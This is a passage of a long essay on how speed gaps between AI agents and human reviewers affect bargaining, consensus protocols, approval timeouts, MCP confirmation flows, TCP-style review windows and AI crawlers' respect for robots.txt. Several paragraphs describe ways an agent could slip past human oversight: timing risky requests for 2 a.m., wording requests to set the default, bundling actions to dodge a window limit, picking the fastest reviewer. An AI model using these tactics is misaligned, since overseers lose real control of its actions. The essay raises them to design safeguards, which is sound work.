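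All these models date from 2025, the two sides were always equally fast, and Sehgal and colleagues had no human comparison group. An operator could also remove much of the problem by adding a clock or a reminder to each message. Without one, a fast party may not make the concessions before a deadline that the theory of revision games predicts. A model that doesn't track the deadline won't concede, and both sides may end up with nothing. Losing track of time also didn't bring the bargaining power that it can in theory, since both sides lost track and 96% of the negotiations without a countdown produced no deal.

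### What people offer a machine

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people play a short version of Rubinstein's alternating-offers game. In March 2026, 78 participants at the University of Osaka each bargained ten times over 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could accept it or make a counter-offer, and the first could then make a final offer. If that failed too, both got nothing. With each new stage, the first player's points kept 60% of their value and the second player's kept 40%.

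Purely selfish players would reason backwards from the last stage, where the first player could keep everything. That is worth 60 points to her one stage earlier, so the second player would have to offer her 60 in the middle stage and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to him at the start, so the first player should open by offering him 16 and keeping 84.

Hardly anyone followed the theory. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. When the model moved first, it offered exactly 40 in 128 of 130 cases. The first player received about 58% of the total payoff when two people played each other, and 62% when a person played first against the model. People moved closer to the theory over the ten rounds, making lower opening offers and becoming more willing to accept low ones.

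People also turned down offers against their own interest. They refused GPT-5.4's opening offer 18 times, and each time their counter-offer, even if accepted, would have been worth less to them than the offer they refused. GPT-5.4 did much the same. It refused 41 human offers, about one in six, and in 40 of those cases its counter-offer would have left it worse off than accepting. Its prompt explained only the rules and the state of the bargaining, whereas a company would probably also tell its agent to bargain hard.

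In a third condition, a person could receive the machine's earnings. Each participant had a 50% chance of being paid according to what an AI agent had earned against someone else. People did not offer the machine significantly more, but they accepted 97.6% of its opening offers below 50 points, compared with 86% when nobody received its earnings. Fu and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to hurt another participant by refusing. However, the instructions mentioned only that a participant's own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have been thinking of their own pay. Each condition also had only 26 participants. If the effect is real, an AI agent that bargains for a person can get low offers accepted more easily than one that bargains for nobody.

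Fu and colleagues varied the opponent and the beneficiary, but not speed. The penalty for delay was a loss of points per refusal, however long a reply took, so GPT-5.4 could gain nothing by replying quickly. The experiment is still relevant to the theory of unequal response times, because that theory relies on the same backward reasoning. If people offer 40 points when the theoretical offer is 16, it is doubtful that they would accept a tenth of a percent from a machine because it replies a thousand times faster.

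### Taking the first offer

A seller's agent that answers within a second may close a deal before a slower rival has made an offer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which language models act for both buyers and sellers. A buyer's agent is told to find the business that meets every requirement at the lowest price, such as a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has outdoor seating. It searches, questions some of the businesses, receives proposals and pays for one.

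Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring a contractor, it was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their positions in the list. These models therefore stopped looking once they had an acceptable offer, rather than generally preferring whatever came first.

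Bansal and colleagues conclude that response speed matters more than quality in such a market, but the selection rates alone can't establish this. If the competing proposals were equally good, as the businesses in the search-order test were, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first. A better test would improve the later proposals by known amounts and find how much better they must be before buyers choose them.

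Indirect evidence suggests that buyers do lose. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the value that customers got from their purchases fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft Research's blog post on the same experiments, describes the set-up as a useful starting point, not a definitive one. The agents also had no chance to learn from earlier purchases, and the models are now at least a year old.

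In this market, only the order in which offers arrive matters. If an agent accepts the first offer, it makes no difference whether the next would have come a second or an hour later. A restaurant owner who answers her own messages would lose to a machine, but so would a slightly slower machine. Accepting the first offer also weakens the buyer's bargaining position, because the buyer never sees the alternatives.

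### What the results mean for the theory

The market simulation comes closest to showing that quick replies win. The buyers' agents accepted early offers even though waiting carried no penalty in the simulation's measure of value, so the result doesn't depend on the penalty for delay that bargaining theory assumes. In Osaka, delay did carry a penalty, but both people and GPT-5.4 left much of their theoretical advantage unused.

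None of these experiments tested whether slowness helps by making a position hard to abandon. Friedman and Oprea's prisoner's dilemma does suggest a disadvantage of slowness that revision games leave out. Players earned points throughout the minute, not only at the deadline, so a player who reacts slowly can lose points the whole time.

Friedman and Oprea never gave two partners different reaction times, but we can calculate the effect from their payoffs. Suppose a player earns 18 for defecting alone and 4 when both defect, and that the fast player F reacts in 0.6 seconds while the slow player S needs 15. If F defects 15 seconds before the end, it gains 2 points because S has no time to retaliate. If S defects at that point instead, it gains less than a tenth of a point before F retaliates, and then loses more than 1.4. F would come out ahead by defecting at any point in the last 35 seconds.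 This advantage doesn't depend on either player's patience.

F could also defect briefly and return to cooperation before S responded. One student tried this repeatedly, but each attempt earned her only a fraction of a cent because her partner was about as quick as she was. She stopped when the partner defected in response. Against a partner who needs 15 seconds to respond, the same trick could keep earning money for most of that time. A slow party may therefore be both hard to move from its position and easy to exploit. For an overseer who discovers violations a week late, the losses from exploitation could easily outweigh the benefit of being hard to move.

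A small change to the Osaka game would directly test how much a bargainer gains from speed. The points would lose value with each second instead of each stage, at the same rate for both sides, and there would be no limit on the number of offers. The machine would take either one second or 30 to reply. Against a person who needs 30 seconds, the unequal-delay formula gives the machine about 97% of the points in the first case and half in the second. People would probably refuse demands well below 97%, but any difference between the two cases would come from speed alone. To test whether slowness helps a bargainer commit to a demand, the experimenter could let both sides revise their demands until a fixed deadline, give the person fewer chances to revise, and count only the final demands.

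## Agreement when no one knows how long a reply will take

The calculations so far assume that each side has a known response time, such as one second for a machine and 30 for a person. In practice, reviewers go to lunch, and networks lose or delay their replies. Computer scientists faced the same problem in databases spread over several machines. Either all the machines must record a payment or all of them must discard it, even if one stops answering halfway through.

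Researchers classify systems by how much the participants can rely on timing. A synchronous system has known limits on how long a message takes to arrive and on how many times faster one participant can run than another. An asynchronous system has neither limit. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines two cases in between, both called partially synchronous. In the first, the limits exist but nobody knows what they are. In the second, the limits are known but hold only from some unknown moment onwards, such as the end of a network outage.

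An unpredictable reviewer is a bigger problem for reaching agreement than a slow one. The limit on relative speed can be set at any ratio, however large, so a reviewer who is 150 times slower than an agent but always answers within five minutes fits into a synchronous system, because a longer silence means that something has gone wrong. A reviewer who usually answers in ten seconds but sometimes takes days, with no known maximum, does not fit.

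### Why silence looks the same as slowness

Suppose an agent asks a manager to approve a payment and hears nothing. Her computer may have crashed, so that she will never answer, or she may be reading the invoice and about to refuse. The agent has received no messages in either case, and a program with fixed rules does the same thing whenever it has received the same messages. If it goes ahead after an hour when she is absent, it also goes ahead after an hour when she is still reading, and her refusal may arrive a minute later. If it always waits for her answer, it waits forever when she is gone. Waiting longer or asking whether she is still there doesn't help, because in an asynchronous system any reply can take longer than the agent waits.

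### The 1985 impossibility result

Adding participants doesn't always let the others carry on without the silent one, as Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. In their model, two or more participants each start with a 0 or a 1 and try to agree on one value. Nobody lies, and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though possibly after a very long delay. The participants have no synchronised clocks, and they follow deterministic rules, so they can't toss coins. At most one of them may stop without warning. Under these conditions, a protocol that allows both outcomes and never produces contradictory decisions can't guarantee that anyone will ever decide.

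A situation is undecided if both outcomes are still possible. The first step of the proof is to show that at least one starting position is undecided. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the outcome. A set of values that leads to 0 can be turned into one that leads to 1 by changing one participant's value at a time. At some point a single change, say to Ann's value, flips the outcome. But Ann might stop before she sends anything. The others would then have to decide without knowing her value, so they would decide the same way in both cases, and her value can't have fixed the outcome.

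Next, take any undecided situation and any message on its way to Ann. The network can always deliver this message, perhaps after some others, so that the system is still undecided afterwards. If it couldn't, there would be two situations, one step apart, where delivering the message leads to 0 in one and to 1 in the other. If someone else takes that step, it can come before or after Ann receives her message with the same result, so it can't change the outcome. If Ann takes the step, suppose she falls silent just before it. The others have to decide without her. But she may only be slow, and what she does when she returns could still lead to either 0 or 1. The others would have decided while both outcomes were open, which is a contradiction.

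Repeating this for each participant in turn produces an endless run in which every message arrives and no participant fails, but nobody decides. Such a run is possible simply because the protocol has to allow for a failure.

The theorem shows that such a run is possible, not that it is likely, since the delays must repeatedly be timed in exactly the wrong way. Fischer and colleagues mention two ways to avoid the problem, either making assumptions about timing or requiring only that a decision come with probability 1. They also show that agreement is possible if a majority of participants are working at the start and none stops after that. The difficulty comes from participants who stop responding midway, as a reviewer does when a call interrupts her.

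### Safety without a guaranteed finish

Dwork and colleagues worked around the result by treating safety and liveness separately. Safety means that no two working participants ever reach different decisions. Liveness means that every working participant eventually decides. Their protocols stay safe however long messages take, and reach a decision once delays have stayed within a limit for long enough.

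A protocol that is correct whenever the network eventually settles down can't produce contradictory decisions even if the network never settles. Any contradiction would happen at some definite moment, and the network could still settle down after that moment, so the protocol would also have failed on a network that eventually settles.

The simplest version covers participants who may stop but never lie. Suppose there are five, and up to two may stop. They take turns as leader. The leader asks which values the others could accept, and proposes one that at least three of the five, including itself, could accept. The participants then lock this value, which means they will accept no other unless they learn of an equally recent or newer lock on a different value. Once three have confirmed the lock, the leader decides. A later leader can't then propose a different value, because it would need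 three acceptances and only two participants remain unlocked. If too few replies arrive, nobody decides and the next leader tries. Once the network settles, all working participants decide within 24 rounds of messages.

This paper won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize. In the prize citation, DISC (2007), a conference on distributed computing, credits it with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

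"Safety" here means that everyone records the same decision, whether or not it is a good one. A protocol can meet this requirement by settling on the release of a program that three machines want to release, even when a person objects, as long as everyone records that decision.

### How long to wait

A system that waits for replies needs a timeout, after which it acts as though no reply will come. Dwork and colleagues warn against choosing a timeout arbitrarily and treating anyone slower as faulty. If the timeout is too short, the protocol may soon count everyone as faulty, and its guarantees don't cover faulty participants. A rule that treats a reviewer as absent after 30 seconds would exclude the most careful reviewers first.

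TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, instead bases its timeout on how long earlier replies took. *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard method. The sender measures each round trip *R*, the time from sending data to receiving confirmation, and keeps a running average *S* and an estimate *V* of how much *R* varies. The first measurement sets *S* = *R* and *V* = *R*/2. Each later one updates *V* to ¾*V* + ¼|*S* − *R*| and then *S* to ⅞*S* + ⅛*R*. The timeout is *S* + 4*V*, with a minimum of one second.

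If the first round trip takes 400 milliseconds, *S* is 400, *V* is 200 and the timeout is 1,200. If the second takes 800, *V* becomes 150 + 100 = 250, *S* becomes 350 + 100 = 450 and the timeout rises to 1,450. A second round trip of 400 would have lowered the timeout to 1,000, because steady replies justify a shorter wait. If the 1,450-millisecond timeout expires, the sender transmits the data again and doubles the timeout to 2,900 milliseconds. If that also expires, the sender retransmits and doubles it to 5,800.

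The same numbers, in seconds instead of milliseconds, would fit a reviewer who took about 7 minutes to answer one request and 13 to answer the next. Her timeout is 24 minutes. If she then goes home for 15 hours, a system that doubles the wait after each reminder will send her five reminders, while one with a fixed timer would send 37.

The method can give people too little time to reply. If a reviewer answers fifty routine requests in ten seconds each, her timeout shrinks to little more than ten seconds, even if the next request is a contract. An agent that chooses the order of its requests could cause this deliberately. A generous minimum timeout for each type of request would prevent it.

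A premature timeout also does little harm in TCP, because the sender only sends the same data again. When engineers cut the initial timeout from three seconds to one, they accepted needless repeats on the roughly 2.5% of connections with round trips longer than a second. A premature timeout does much more harm if an agent responds to it by making a payment.

### Quorums and vetoes

Agreement requires more participants when some of them may lie or behave erratically. Dwork and colleagues show that if up to *f* participants may be faulty in this way, agreement under partial synchrony requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants. In their protocol for signed messages, a quorum of 2*f* + 1 participants must confirm a decision. If one of four participants may be faulty, three must confirm.

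With four participants, one of them faulty, a decision needs a quorum of three. A quorum of four might never form, because the faulty participant may not answer, and a quorum of two would let separate pairs reach different decisions. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest and won't confirm conflicting decisions. Uncertain timing is part of the reason so many participants are needed. In a synchronous system with unforgeable signatures, agreement is possible with any number of faulty participants.

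Suppose that three of the four participants are machines that reply in one second, and the fourth is a person who needs five minutes. The protocol is designed to continue while one participant is silent, so the three machines can form a quorum and decide without her. She eventually learns the decision and has to record it too, even if she disagrees with it. If she had a veto, each step that needed her consent would take five minutes, and if she never replied there would be no decision.

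Adding people to the group would give people more influence. Every quorum includes at least one person if *f* + 1 of the 3*f* + 1 participants are people. With two people and two machines, any quorum of three contains a person, so the machines can't decide alone, and they usually have to wait only for the quicker of the two people. But a person who approves everything unread adds no protection, because the two machines can then decide with her signature.

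The guarantee also assumes that at most *f* participants fail. Three copies of the same AI model may share a flaw and fail together, and a group of four cannot tolerate three failures.

### Who gains from a person's silence

A human approver who hasn't answered may be refusing, away or still thinking. The default rule for silence treats all three cases the same way, and it largely determines who holds power.

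Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. In an eight-hour day she gets through 96. If silence counts as consent, the other 904 go ahead unreviewed, and an agent that wants to avoid scrutiny can send its riskiest requests at two in the morning. If silence counts as refusal, the 904 wait. The reviewer can then block an action simply by not answering, but the company loses the work and has a reason to relax the rule or press her to approve faster. Passing unanswered requests to a colleague only postpones the choice between these rules, since the colleague may not answer either.

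Treating silence as refusal isn't always safe. If an agent asks to disconnect a server that intruders are using and nobody answers, the intruders stay connected. Under the same rule, an unanswered "May I shut down the pump?" leaves the pump running, while an unanswered "May I keep the pump running?" shuts it down, so an agent that writes its own requests can choose the default. The overseer can prevent this by specifying in advance what happens to each kind of equipment or account when nobody answers.

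The same choice arises with permission to keep operating. In *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, King Yew C compares a kill switch, which someone has to use, with an expiry date on an agent's authority. He prefers expiry because the agent stops unless someone renews its authority, even if nobody notices a problem. He founded a company with a commercial interest in such controls, but he points to an existing example in British banking. Customers can authorise a provider to make repeated payments within set limits, in some cases until a fixed end date, and the bank refuses any payment outside those terms.

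Expiry also takes up the reviewer's time. If a hundred agents need daily renewal and each renewal takes five minutes, she spends more than eight hours a day on them. She will probably start approving them unread, and expiry will then no longer protect anyone.

### Retrying without acting twice

When a request times out, the sender can't tell whether the request got lost or only the reply did. If an agent asks a bank to pay $500, gets no reply and asks again, the bank may pay twice. King Yew C points out that this can happen when every component works as designed. The second request looks authorised, and nobody is watching at the moment of payment.

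The standard way to make retries safe is to make the request idempotent, which means repeating it has no further effect. The agent attaches a unique idempotency key to each payment. The bank stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. For approvals that arrive late, the key also has to identify the request the person approved, so that one "yes" can't authorise two payments.

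### How agent protocols wait for people

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications to servers, which provide outside tools and data. Before the release of 28 July 2026, a server that needed user input partway through a request had to keep a connection open while it waited. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a replacement that needs no open connection. Supabase, a database company, wants to use it to ask for confirmation before its tools run a query that would delete data.

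Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out how a server can get a user's input partway through a request. The server replies with a list of questions and ends the request. It can attach data that records its progress. The client puts the questions to the user, then sends the original request again with the answers and that data. The server must not rely on the client doing so. If the server asks before it acts and gets no answer, the action therefore does not happen. The specification recommends that the saved data expire after a short time, which in practice sets a deadline for the user.

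Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three replies to a server's question. "Accept" and "decline" are explicit choices. "Cancel" means that the user dismissed the question without choosing, for instance by closing the window, or that the page failed to load. This separates refusal from some kinds of absence, but a user who is still thinking sends nothing, just like one who has left. Servers may ask again after a cancellation, and they can supply default answers, which the client should fill in beforehand. The user still has to submit the form, but a hurried user may submit the defaults unchanged.

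The client resumes by resending the request, which brings back the risk that the server acts on it twice. The specification recommends tying the saved data to one user and one request, but warns that this doesn't stop someone from using the data twice. A server that must act only once has to enforce that itself. *The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, reports that US National Security Agency guidance noted in May 2026 that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency.

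For longer jobs, *Tasks*, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol, lets the server return a task number at once, and the client then checks on progress at intervals. In the draft of the extension, a task is working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, also has a state for tasks that need input. With a separate waiting state, the client can tell that the job has stopped for an answer and isn't merely slow, but not whether the person is thinking or has left.

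The task number can get lost. TinyFish's *MCP's New Tasks Primitive Formalizes the Handoff Problem* describes this flaw in an earlier version, where a client that missed the first reply had no task number and couldn't safely retry. In the draft, the server still creates the number and the client can't list its tasks, so the flaw appears to remain unless the tool has its own protection against duplicates.

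Each task can also have a time limit, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete it. The limit is one minute or one hour in the draft's examples, and a person who answers later may find the task gone. The client can ask the server to cancel a task, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and may finish the work anyway. A user can hold up a task more reliably by withholding an answer it needs than by trying to cancel it.

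## Flow control: letting the slow receiver set the pace

A slow computer on the internet also holds back a fast one by withholding a reply. Under TCP, a sender may transmit only a limited amount of data, the window, before the receiver confirms that some of it has arrived. This mechanism, called flow control, works without an estimate of either side's speed, because the sender can't get further ahead than the window allows.

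### How the window works

Under the current standard, Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, each confirmation gives the next byte the receiver expects and the number of further bytes it will accept, called the window. Say a phone has room for 60,000 bytes and a server sends that much at once, then has to stop. If an app on the phone has processed 20,000 bytes, the phone confirms all 60,000 and offers a new window of 20,000. If the app then freezes, the server fills that space too, and the phone's next confirmation sets the window to zero.

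A closed window could leave both sides stuck if the message that reopens it gets lost, because the phone would wait for data while the server waited for permission to send it. The server therefore sends small probes at growing intervals, and the phone answers each one with its current window. The phone may keep the window closed indefinitely, and the server must keep the connection open as long as the phone answers the probes. The standard's example of a receiver that might need this is a printer that has run out of paper.

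Answers to these probes distinguish a busy receiver from an absent one, which the agent protocols described above can't do while a user is still thinking. A reviewer's software could answer probes for her, but those answers would show only that her computer was working, not that she was at her desk.

The basic window field has 16 bits, so the largest window is 65,535 bytes, or 524,280 bits. If confirmations take 100 milliseconds to come back, the sender can transmit one window every 100 milliseconds, or about 5.2 million bits per second. A sender with a gigabit connection transmits the whole window in about half a millisecond and waits for the other 99.5 milliseconds. Most systems now support larger windows, but throughput still can't exceed the window divided by the round-trip time, however fast the connection is.

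### Protecting the shared network

Flow control protects the receiver, but not the network between it and the sender. Fifty senders can all stay within their receivers' windows and still overload a link they share. Congestion control is meant to prevent this.

The early internet had too little flow control. In October 1986, it suffered the first of a series of collapses. Throughput between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) set out to explain these collapses. Badly set timers made senders retransmit packets (the small units in which data travels) that the overloaded network had delayed but not lost, and the copies added to the overload.

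Jacobson's remedy follows from the principle that a connection in steady operation should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Each sender keeps a second limit, the congestion window, and sends no more than the smaller of the two windows allows. The congestion window starts at one packet and grows by one for every confirmation, so it doubles with each round trip. The sender treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion. It records half the current window and resets the window to one packet. The window then grows quickly back to the recorded size, and after that by only about one packet per round trip. Engineers call this pattern additive increase and multiplicative decrease.

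The increase is cautious because traffic can overload a network much faster than the network can clear the backlog. But a sender can't stop increasing, since the network signals when there is too much traffic but not when there is room for more. If two senders share a link equally and one leaves, half the capacity stays unused until the other widens its window.

The pattern also tends to even out the senders' shares of the link. Suppose two senders have windows of 50 and 10 packets, and the link overflows when the total reaches 60. Both halve their windows, to 25 and 5, and then grow by one packet per round trip until they reach 40 and 20. After the next overflow they reach 35 and 25. The gap shrinks because each halving cuts it in half and the equal growth that follows leaves it unchanged. This works only if both senders follow the rule, detect the overflow at the same time and have equal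 round-trip times.

Jacobson tested the remedy with four transfers over one link that could carry 25 kilobytes of data per second. Without it, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 and one got 0.5, and needless repeats used up the rest. With the remedy, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link. Two transfers got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5. The slower two had receivers running older software that confirmed several packets at a time, which made their senders transmit in bursts and lose three times as many packets.

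### A window for unreviewed actions

The same rule can govern an AI agent that works faster than people can check it. Suppose the agent may have at most 20 unreviewed actions at a time, and each review comes back 10 minutes after the action. It can then complete at most 20 actions every 10 minutes, or 2 a minute. If it acts every 2 seconds, it uses up its allowance in 40 seconds and has to wait for reviews, so even an agent a thousand times faster would average 2 a minute.

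The limit reduces output. The 2-second agent could take 14,400 actions in an eight-hour day but completes only about 960, so the company gives up 93% of what the agent could do. With an agent ten times faster, it gives up more than 99%. The pressure to raise the limit therefore grows as models get faster.

Getting all 20 reviews back within 10 minutes may also take 20 people. If a single reviewer spends 10 minutes on each action, the agent completes only 6 an hour, and each action waits 200 minutes for its result. A wider window would lengthen this wait without adding output. Jacobson describes the same effect in a network: if a route holds 16 packets and the sender's window is 22, six packets sit permanently in a queue. A single reviewer needs a window of only two, with one action under review and one ready to follow, and the other 18 mostly add to what the company may have to undo.

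A window is a compromise between treating silence as consent and treating it as refusal. The earlier reviewer can check 96 of an agent's 1,000 daily requests, so if silence counts as consent, 904 actions go ahead unreviewed each day. With a window of 20, the agent completes at most 116 actions on the first day, the 96 she reviews plus 20 she hasn't reviewed yet. It can still take its riskiest actions at two in the morning, but after at most 20 it has to stop until she reviews some of them.

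What the company counts also matters. TCP counts bytes, not packets, so a sender can't get around the limit by putting more into each packet. An agent limited to 20 actions could combine 50 file changes into one action, or make one payment of $50,000 instead of 100 payments of $500. Limits on money or on lines of changed code would prevent this. If nobody can undo an action, even one unreviewed action may be too many, so the agent should wait for approval before taking it.

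TCP is a poor model in one respect. The standard strongly discourages a receiver from shrinking a window it has already offered, but an overseer who discovers a problem must be able to close the window at once.

Review queues can become congested too. If a hundred agents each have a window of 20 and share a team that completes 2 reviews a minute, up to 2,000 actions can be open at once, and at that point a new one waits almost 17 hours for its review. The company could adapt Jacobson's remedy by halving every agent's window when the wait passes half an hour and enlarging it by one action at a time when the wait is short. Halving an agent's window after a bad action would be less reliable, because a reviewer must first recognise the action as bad, whereas TCP detects a missing packet automatically.

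### How senders and receivers get round the rules

A TCP sender gains little by ignoring the receiver's window, because the receiver discards any data it has no room for. But an agent's payment goes through even if the reviewer has no time to look at it. A similar window for an agent's actions therefore works only if the agent obeys it or something between the agent and the bank enforces it.

The internet standard makes congestion control mandatory, but relies on each sender to run it on its own machine. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) warned in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* that a designer can't count on universal compliance, since equipment malfunctions and people may alter the software to get more bandwidth. When a gateway (a computer that forwards traffic between networks) serves packets in order of arrival, anyone who sends fast enough can take almost the entire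 link.

A sender can also take more than its share while obeying the rule. Suppose ten people share a link and each connection gets an equal part of the capacity. If nine of them open one connection each and the tenth opens ten, the tenth gets 10/19 of the capacity, or 53%. An AI company that runs a hundred copies of an agent, each with its own window, takes more than its share of a review team's time in the same way.

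Connections with short round trips also have an advantage. With equal windows, a connection with a round trip of 10 milliseconds carries ten times as much data per second as one with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, and its window grows more often because growth happens once per round trip. Under flow control, the sender's own speed doesn't matter, but a sender whose receiver answers quickly can send more in the same time, so an agent that can choose its reviewer has a reason to choose the quickest one.

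A receiver can also be programmed to cheat. *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed that a receiver, such as a web browser, could make a standard sender transmit arbitrarily fast. The weakness was in the rules for senders, not in faulty programs. One method is to confirm data before it arrives. This makes the route appear faster and less congested than it is, so the sender widens its window. The receiver gets its file sooner, which leaves less capacity for everyone else on the route.

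A reviewer who approves actions without reading them has the same effect. If she clicks "approve" after 5 seconds instead of 10 minutes, a window of 20 allows 240 actions a minute. The agent, which acts every 2 seconds, takes only 30 a minute, so the limit no longer restrains it, although the company's records list every action as reviewed.

Savage and colleagues also showed that a change to TCP could remove the weakness. The sender could, for example, put an unpredictable number in each packet and accept a confirmation only if it proves that the receiver has seen the number. The equivalent for a reviewer would be a question she can answer only after reading the request, though she might ask another AI system to answer it.

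### Enforcement inside the network

Jacobson had already concluded that senders can keep a network from overloading but can't ensure that they share it fairly. Only the gateways, where the senders' traffic meets, have enough information to ensure fairness. Fair queueing works at the gateway, which keeps a separate queue for each user and serves the queues in turn, so a user who sends too fast only lengthens their own queue.

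John Nagle proposed this first, but his version took one packet from each queue, which favoured users with large packets. Demers and colleagues corrected it by working out when each packet would finish if the gateway sent a single bit from each queue in turn, and then sending whole packets in that order. If *R* is the number of such rounds completed when a packet arrives, *P* the packet's length in bits, and *F*′ the finishing number of the same user's previous packet, the new packet's finishing number is

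*F* = max(*F*′, *R*) + *P*.

The gateway always sends the packet with the smallest *F* next. If one user sends packets of 1,000 bits and another sends packets of 100, about ten small packets go out for each large one, and both users get the same capacity.

No user gets more than they ask for, and any capacity that light users don't need goes to the others. If three users ask for 2, 8 and 10 units of a link that carries 12, they get 2, 5 and 5.

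In a simulation by Demers and colleagues, one source sent data at twice the speed of the outgoing line. When the gateway served packets in order of arrival, this source almost completely shut out a file transfer and a person typing commands. With fair queueing, the file transfer and the typist both got their fair share. The fast source got much less than its fair share, because the gateway also counted the packets it discarded against that source's share.

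Fair queueing changes senders' incentives. In another simulation, two transfers used Jacobson's remedy and two used a cruder method. The cruder transfers got more data through when packets were served in order of arrival, but those using Jacobson's remedy got more through under fair queueing. Light users also get quicker service, because their occasional packets don't wait behind someone else's long queue. But senders still need to restrain themselves. When they never adjusted their windows, a heavily overloaded gateway using fair queueing carried 12% less useful traffic than the link could handle.

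A company can put a gateway of this kind between its agents and its bank, and release payments only after review. The agents can't get round the gateway by acting faster, provided they have no other route to the money. The gateway can also keep one agent from taking up all the reviewers' time.

The gateway still needs a rule for who counts as one user. If each program counts separately, people will run more programs to get a larger share. Demers and colleagues chose a compromise, counting each pair of sender and receiver as one user, but an attacker can then flood the link by sending packets to many destinations. If AI agents each get an equal share, whoever runs the most copies gets the most capacity. Dividing capacity equally among companies instead requires the gateway to identify which company runs each agent.

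### How websites limit AI agents

Websites now face this problem with AI agents and crawlers, the programs that fetch pages in bulk. TCP gives them little protection. Its window keeps a website from sending pages faster than the visitor can take them in, but requests for pages are tiny, and a visitor can make thousands of them. Websites therefore ask visitors to limit themselves, using signals that visitors can ignore. A file called robots.txt lists what automated visitors may fetch and can specify a minimum time between pages. An overloaded server can also reply with an error and a Retry-After header, the web's closest equivalent to a closed window, which tells the visitor how long to wait.

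Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, observed 130 self-declared bots on their university's websites over 40 days, and tried three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Those that help websites rank higher in search results complied most. Search engines' own crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and programs collecting data for AI models fell in between. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

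Behaviour had not improved much by the autumn of 2026, when Chen, Canini and colleagues tested AI search services that fetch pages to answer users' questions (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). They set up two websites, deliberately returned errors and logged every request. No service waited as long as the Retry-After header specified, and only Anthropic's program requested robots.txt. OpenAI says the rules in robots.txt may not apply when a person has prompted the visit. The table shows how many requests a single question caused.

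| Website's response | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal page (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Access denied or page missing | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirect (redirects followed) | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

Anthropic's program ignored the requested waiting time but added no load, because it gave up after one server error. OpenAI's program tried again. xAI's sent several requests at once whether or not there was an error. All three services also reuse a stored page to answer other users' questions, which saves the website some requests. Chen and colleagues counted requests to small test sites and didn't measure the load on a busy one.

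AI companies have little to lose by annoying a website, and websites get little in return for serving them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 data from Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic. Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a website, OpenAI's about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. These ratios are unstable. In *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents*, Chopra quotes Cloudflare's chief executive giving figures of 6, 250 and 6,000, although the three companies rank in the same order.

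Many websites now block AI crawlers instead of asking them to hold back. Cloudflare began to block them by default in July 2025. *Towards an Agent-First Web* reports that over the following half year, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a tool that recognises and blocks mechanical patterns of access, even when the requests are spread across a data centre's addresses. By the tool's own estimates, it can cut traffic by 90% to 95% in many real cases. One user, the Community Science Institute, publishes its data for anyone to use but had to keep crawlers from slowing the site down for people.

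A block is much cruder than a window because it stops a visitor instead of slowing it to a pace the website can handle. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) points out that blocking a company's crawler can also stop its legitimate work, such as indexing pages for search. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) warns that publishers that block AI crawlers may appear less often in AI answers and lose readers. In that study, just under 60% of the top 500 news sites used robots.txt to ask at least some AI crawlers to stay away, compared with under 10% of top retailers.

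Blocking by address works only if the website can tell which requests belong together. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks and looked like those of an ordinary browser. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting providers, so a filter aimed at data centres would have missed most of them. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth lets automated visitors sign their requests, so that a website could give each company one share however many addresses it uses. But if a company doesn't sign, its requests look like they come from many separate visitors, and a website can't slow them down without slowing down real people too.

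## Markets: batch auctions, speed bumps and trading halts

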